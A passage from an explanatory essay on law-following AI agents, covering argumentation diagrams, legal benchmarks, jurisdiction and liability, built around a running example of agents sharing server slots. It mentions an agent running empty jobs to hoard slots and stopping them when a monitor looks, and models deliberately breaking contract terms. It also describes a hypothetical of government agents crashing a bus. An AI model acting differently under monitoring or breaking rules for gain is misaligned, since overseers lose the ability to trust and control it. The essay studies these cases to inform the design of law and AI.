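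Boella and colleagues suggest that users could choose to let software handle some of their compliance. In an online community that bans nudity, for example, a player's avatar could automatically disable any action that breaks the ban. An owner on the server could likewise install a small program that releases a slot whenever the owner cancels the job. This prevents accidental violations without forcing anything on agents whose owners decline.

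### Officials and arguments

Boella and colleagues want officials to resolve conflicts between norms as well as fill gaps, because people in virtual worlds keep inventing actions that no rule foresaw. They write that at some point it is no longer viable to see a normative system as a "self contained logical system". Such an official would settle the clash between the backup rule and the later general rule, which defeasible logic left unresolved.

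Calegari, Omicini and Sartor, in *Computable Law as Argumentation-based MAS*, give a larger role to the agents. They describe a city of self-driving cars in which a passenger says only "bring me to the hospital". The car plans a route under national and local rules, revises it when a crash blocks the road, and communicates with other cars and junction managers. It may have to break a traffic rule to save a life. Agents exchange arguments about what is happening and what the law requires, and try to reach a consensus. The system represents the traffic laws as an electronic institution, whose rules the agents can question as well as follow.

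Formal theories of argumentation show how a program could evaluate such an exchange. Each argument is a point in a diagram, and an arrow from one to another is an attack. A's case might begin as follows:

1. A owes a fine, because it kept an unused slot.
2. The slot was in use, because A's process was waiting for data. This attacks argument 1.
3. A knew by half past one that no data would come. This attacks argument 2.

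Nothing attacks argument 3, so the program accepts it. It then rejects argument 2 and accepts argument 1. If A replies that the message about the data arrived only after two, this reply and argument 3 attack each other. A cautious program accepts neither, so it can no longer decide whether A owes the fine. The dispute now depends only on when the message arrived, which the program can't determine from the diagram.

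Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists areas of law where researchers have applied such diagrams, including American trade secrets and the ownership of wild animals. The advantage of these diagrams is that they provide a step-by-step justification that a person can check.

Argument alone is unlikely to settle disputes on the server. A loses 5 units if it admits that the message came early, so it has no reason to concede, and B has no reason to withdraw the complaint. Two cars that will meet at a junction in half a second have no time to argue. The institutions proposed by Calegari and colleagues can also detect violations and apply sanctions, so they do not rely on persuasion alone. This proposal fits best with that of Boella and colleagues if the agents supply the arguments and an official decides whatever the agents leave unresolved. The official should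 not be one of the agents waiting for A's slot.

### Applying human law to AI agents

The agents on the server are also subject to rules the operator did not write. Their owners have signed contracts, and some of their jobs may use personal data that the law protects. The expanding work of such agents raises the question of whether they should follow human law themselves.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should follow the law, at least where the stakes are high. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court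 decisions directly.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines that operate properly are "embodiments of law". A conventional program can only execute its rules, whereas an agent that reads a statute can misread it, or understand it and not follow it.

The case for law-following agents is that an agent that reliably did what its principal intended would commit crimes for a criminal principal. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a government's AI agents hacking a self-driving campaign bus and steering it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. Human officials might refuse such an order on moral grounds or from fear of prison, but an AI agent need not have either motive. Lawsuits afterward offer little protection against governments, which often have legal immunity.

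Developers could instead choose ethical values for their agents, but O'Keefe and colleagues object that such values lack legitimacy. They cite a dispute from early 2024, when Google's Gemini generated racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and critics accused AI companies of imposing their politics. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures. People broadly agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about their meaning. These advantages correspond closely to Hart's rules of recognition, change and adjudication.

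In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues draw another argument from the law of agency. They stress that this law developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty helps stop a principal from profiting by having someone else do the harm. If AI agents have no such duty, a principal who replaces employees with them removes that safeguard.

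In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to use law in the design of AI. Developers could design systems to comply with legal rules. They could adapt lawyers' methods of interpretation, for example to help a model apply a developer's vague instruction to a new situation. They could also borrow legal structures, much as the server's operator might borrow the idea of an appeal. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum that other methods must supplement.

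### How well language models handle law

Much of the published evidence is about models that newer ones have replaced. O'Keefe and colleagues cite results from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-4 applied rules correctly to given facts in 82.2 per cent of cases, and its explanations were correct in 79.7 per cent. Models did worse when they had to recall the rule themselves, answering 59.2 per cent correctly. This weakness matters less on the server, where the operator can supply the text of every rule.

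Language models improved quickly on legal tests. Lawfare reports that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no more than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025.

An examination question usually states the facts, so a high grade does not show that a model can work out whether A's message arrived before two. Lawfare also warns that test questions can leak into training data and that results from one country's law may not hold for another's. Judges' published opinions are an imperfect guide too, since they often omit some of the reasoning behind the decision.

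Some tests compare models with ordinary people rather than with a correct answer. When jurors judge whether omitting a precaution was negligent, they tend to give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Language models showed the same tendency, so they may predict a jury's decision well even where experts think the jury is wrong.

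None of these tests measures whether agents obey rules. In the contract experiments described earlier, models often broke terms deliberately, so an agent may know what a rule requires and still not comply.

### Whose law, and how strictly

Suppose A's owner lives in Spain, the server is in Ireland, A's developer is in California and the data concern people in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list all these kinds of connection as possible grounds for deciding which country's law an agent should follow. They suggest giving agents up-to-date collections of each country's laws and rules for choosing among them. An agent could not always obey every law at once, since one country may require it to disclose data that another requires it to keep secret.

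The agent also needs a method of interpretation. Lawfare raises the question of whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, or a purposivist, who reads them in light of their aim. The idle process raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Human judges reach different conclusions, which appeals gradually resolve, but a developer that trained one model to be a textualist would choose the method for millions of copies at once.

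Strict compliance can also cause problems. Lawfare notes that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. Some violations also benefit the group, as when an agent keeps a spare slot for an urgent job. Contract law often allows for such violations by awarding money instead of ordering performance, but an agent that treated every breach as forbidden would lose the benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues limit this difficulty by focusing on areas such as constitutional and criminal law.

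### Who is responsible

AI agents currently have no legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making them "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Recent laws in California and New York, which Kolt and colleagues cite, are a smaller step. They refer to AI conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it, such as extortion or theft.

Critics at the 2025 workshop feared that the proposal would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the new category describes more accurately what these companies do, which is to create and direct a new kind of actor. They add that developers and principals should have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. The reply is sound as long as developers and principals have that duty. If a court could find only A at fault, and A owned nothing, nobody would compensate B.

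Other critics thought it unfair to give an agent duties without some rights. To decide whether an agent broke the law, a court might have to let somebody speak for it and appeal on its behalf. Lawfare accepts that this seems correct but suggests that AI agents would need far fewer rights than people have.

Another option is to hold developers and owners liable, which gives them a reason to prevent harm. But insurers will often pay the damages, and liability then makes agents safer only if insurers can price the risk accurately or press their customers to reduce it. Some participants argued that insurance has not done this for cybersecurity. It may also seem unjust to hold an owner fully responsible when an agent chooses criminal means to carry out an innocent request.

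Courts would also need a standard of care. Lawfare quotes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same activity. Suppose human drivers injure somebody on 10 trips in a million and AI drivers on 4. If each group makes half the trips, the combined rate is 7, and an AI model with a rate of 5 meets the standard. Once AI drivers make 90 per cent of the trips, the combined rate falls to 4.6, and the same model fails. The standard becomes stricter as AI drivers make a larger share of the trips, even if the law doesn't change.

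Many offences also require a state of mind, such as intent. If the operator bans jobs that agents run "in order to" keep a slot, an official has to establish why A ran its jobs. Workshop participants were evenly split on whether a human's mental state is an inner experience or whatever best explains the person's behaviour. For AI, most preferred some version of the second view. On that view, the official could find that A intended to hoard if it ran empty jobs only when it had a spare slot and stopped them whenever a monitor looked. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention the simpler option of writing laws for AI agents that do not refer to mental states.

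Finally, the strength of the argument from legitimacy depends on the institutions that make the law. Kolt and colleagues base it on democracies under the rule of law, and O'Keefe and colleagues on republics with elected legislatures and independent courts. A government without such institutions could use law-following agents to carry out repressive laws more reliably than human officials would. The server's operator was not elected either, and the release rule binds the twenty owners mainly because they agreed to it when they joined. An agent that follows human law therefore has to obey the rule only as far as that agreement is valid.
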